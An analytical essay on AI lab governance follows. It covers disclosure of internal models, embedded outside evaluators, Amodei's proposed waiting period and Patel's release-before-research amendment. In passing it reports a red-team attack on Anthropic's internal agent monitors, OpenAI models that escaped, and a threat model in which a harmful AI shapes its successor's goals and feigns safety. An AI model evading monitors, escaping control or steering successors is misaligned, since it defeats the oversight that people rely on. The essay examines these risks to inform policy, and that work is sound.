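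A lab could still understate its models' capabilities, since nobody outside could check. The duty to publish might also discourage it from looking for problems it would then have to admit. Charnock and colleagues think a written record gives labs some reason to be truthful, because regulators can later compare it with the facts. The best remedy they offer is to give outsiders access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks from internal use.

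### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents this as the first step in a plan and argues that labs should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports.

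Such access can reveal problems that no published document describes. Before the September pledge, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz accepts that labs are letting evaluators in but says Anthropic and OpenAI have not granted the full employee-like access they promised, largely because they want to protect their intellectual property.

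METR's November report on Anthropic is the clearest public result of outside access so far, although the pledge may not have led to it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says that Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. But METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the report they published on 5 November, so some of the work seems to have started before the agreement and the pledge.

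An embedded evaluator can learn of a new model on the day staff get it. How soon the public learns of it depends on what the evaluator may publish. Anthropic's cuts to the November report suggest that evaluators need the right to publish some facts without the company's permission. A few facts would be enough to date each model, for example that it exists, when its training ended and when the company first used it internally.

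### A waiting period

Amodei's November essay outlines principles for a federal law, including audits, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. According to The Straits Times, he proposes that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. During the wait, the lab could test the model while older models did the research.

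Suppose that after the wait a lab needs $c$ days to build the next model with the help of the current one. If the wait lasts $w$ days, a chain of models that each help to build the next can grow by at most

$$\frac{365}{c+w}$$

models a year. With $c$ at 60 days, a 14-day wait lowers this from about 6 to 5, and a 90-day wait lowers it to between 2 and 3. If AI cuts $c$ to 10 days, the chain could grow by more than 36 models a year without a wait, but by only 15 with a 14-day wait and fewer than 4 with a 90-day one. A fixed wait therefore slows a lab more as its research speeds up. These values of $c$ are invented.

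Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. Amodei argues that even this wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. In that case, 14-day waits would total 84 days, and 90-day waits would total almost a year and a half.

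A 90-day wait gives a lab time to catch up on disclosure, but the lab could still disclose nothing during that time.

### Release before research

On 2 December, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI, proposed an amendment in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). Every lab would have to keep a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Labs could take as long as they needed to make a model safe before release, and the public version could have stronger safeguards. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had also been out.

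Brinton had proposed a simpler rule in November: labs could not use a model for their own research until they released it. He thinks this rule alone would not slow the labs enough. But the rule is clear, and it would let the labs keep their revenue and the United States keep its lead over China.

Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 March and releases it on 30 April.

| Rule | Earliest use in building a successor | How long the public has had the model by then |
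|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 March | It waits another 60 days |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 15 March | It waits another 46 days |
| Amodei's proposal, with a 90-day wait | 30 May | 30 days, but only because the lab chose to release it |
| Brinton's rule | 30 April | 0 days |
| Patel's amendment | 29 July | 90 days |

If the lab never released the model, Amodei's proposal would still let it use the model for research from 30 May, but the other two proposals would never allow that use. Patel expects this difference to matter soon, because he thinks the leading labs will lose interest in releasing their best models. To release a model, a lab has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks that are useless for AI research, such as making slides. New models may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs. The lab may also expect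 to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models.

Patel's main argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. A rogue model inside a data centre could corrupt the training data of future models, and he believes a lab must solve every problem of public release before it can trust a model to help build the next one. Internal models have already harmed outsiders. Both incidents OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 involved models the public could not use, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes.

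His argument is strong where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, but weaker where it comes from the user. A model that reliably does what people ask might be fairly safe for vetted researchers to use, but very dangerous if it were available to somebody who wants to build a biological weapon. A lab with such a model would need safeguards for public use that it does not need for its own research.

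### Dangerous capabilities and rivals

Safeguards can fail, and releasing a model gives a determined attacker unlimited time to look for ways around them. Safeguards also reduce what outsiders can learn from a release. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to catch up. Outsiders then couldn't test the ability that matters most for self-improvement. Letting independent evaluators test the unrestricted version and publish its scores would partly solve this problem.

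Refusals would not fully protect a lab from its rivals, who could still distil the model's answers on other subjects. AI Futures Notes describes faster AI research by others as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since it speeds up progress everywhere and shrinks the leader's advantage.

Charnock and colleagues warn that some disclosures could speed up the race between labs, while Brinton thinks the current secrecy intensifies it unnecessarily. The effect probably depends on what rivals already believe. Seeing the real figures would give a lab less reason to hurry if it had overestimated a competitor's hidden lead, and more if it had underestimated it. This is a reason to tell regulators first when a figure mainly reveals a lab's strategy.

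### Ways around the rules

A rule that applies only once a model is deployed gives labs a reason to avoid calling its use deployment. A lab might describe months of daily use as testing, or keep training a model so that it is never finished. Anthropic has promised to wait for 14 days "after training" a model, but Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that staff widely used Mythos "during the later stages of its development". A lab whose staff already rely on intermediate versions could get most of the model's benefit before the wait begins.

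It is also hard to say when one model has helped to build another. Writing training code clearly counts, but generating training data or fixing a security hole in the research computers may not. Anthropic's promise covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so the same model could apparently work on safety during those 14 days. Some methods serve both purposes, and a lab under pressure would be tempted to classify them as safety work.

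A lab could get around a release requirement by offering a weak version at an enormous price and claiming that the public had access. Lawmakers could limit the difference in capability between the internal and public versions and set a minimum number of users, but somebody would have to measure both. A rule based on tasks, like the definition Charnock and colleagues use, would at least make it matter less what a lab calls the activity.

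### The dangers of holding models back

AI Futures Notes, which warned in mid-2026 that delayed releases widen the gap between internal and public models, argues that labs should release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that purpose. Otherwise, an AI with harmful goals could automate research inside a lab and shape the goals of its successor. A safety test before the successor's public release might come too late, because the dangerous step would already have happened inside the company, and the successor could pretend to be safe or help its makers win the political argument for releasing it.

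Earlier release would also let more researchers study a model and more defenders use it to fix software. AI Futures Notes argues that giving access only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would lose most of these benefits.

AI Futures Notes accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It is uncertain about the overall effect over the next one to five years, and suspects that delay does more harm than good in the longer run. It considers a strategy of always keeping public models well behind private ones, which would give defenders a lasting advantage. But this would cost the labs a lot of revenue, and if the public models later caught up in one jump, society would be less prepared than if the models had improved gradually.

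According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one.

AI Futures Notes lists three existing laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, among the measures that could delay public release, because some of their requirements apply only once a model is released. A lab that keeps a model to itself never has to publish SB 53's report on it. Lawmakers could remove that advantage by requiring a version of the same report when the lab's researchers start to rely on the model.
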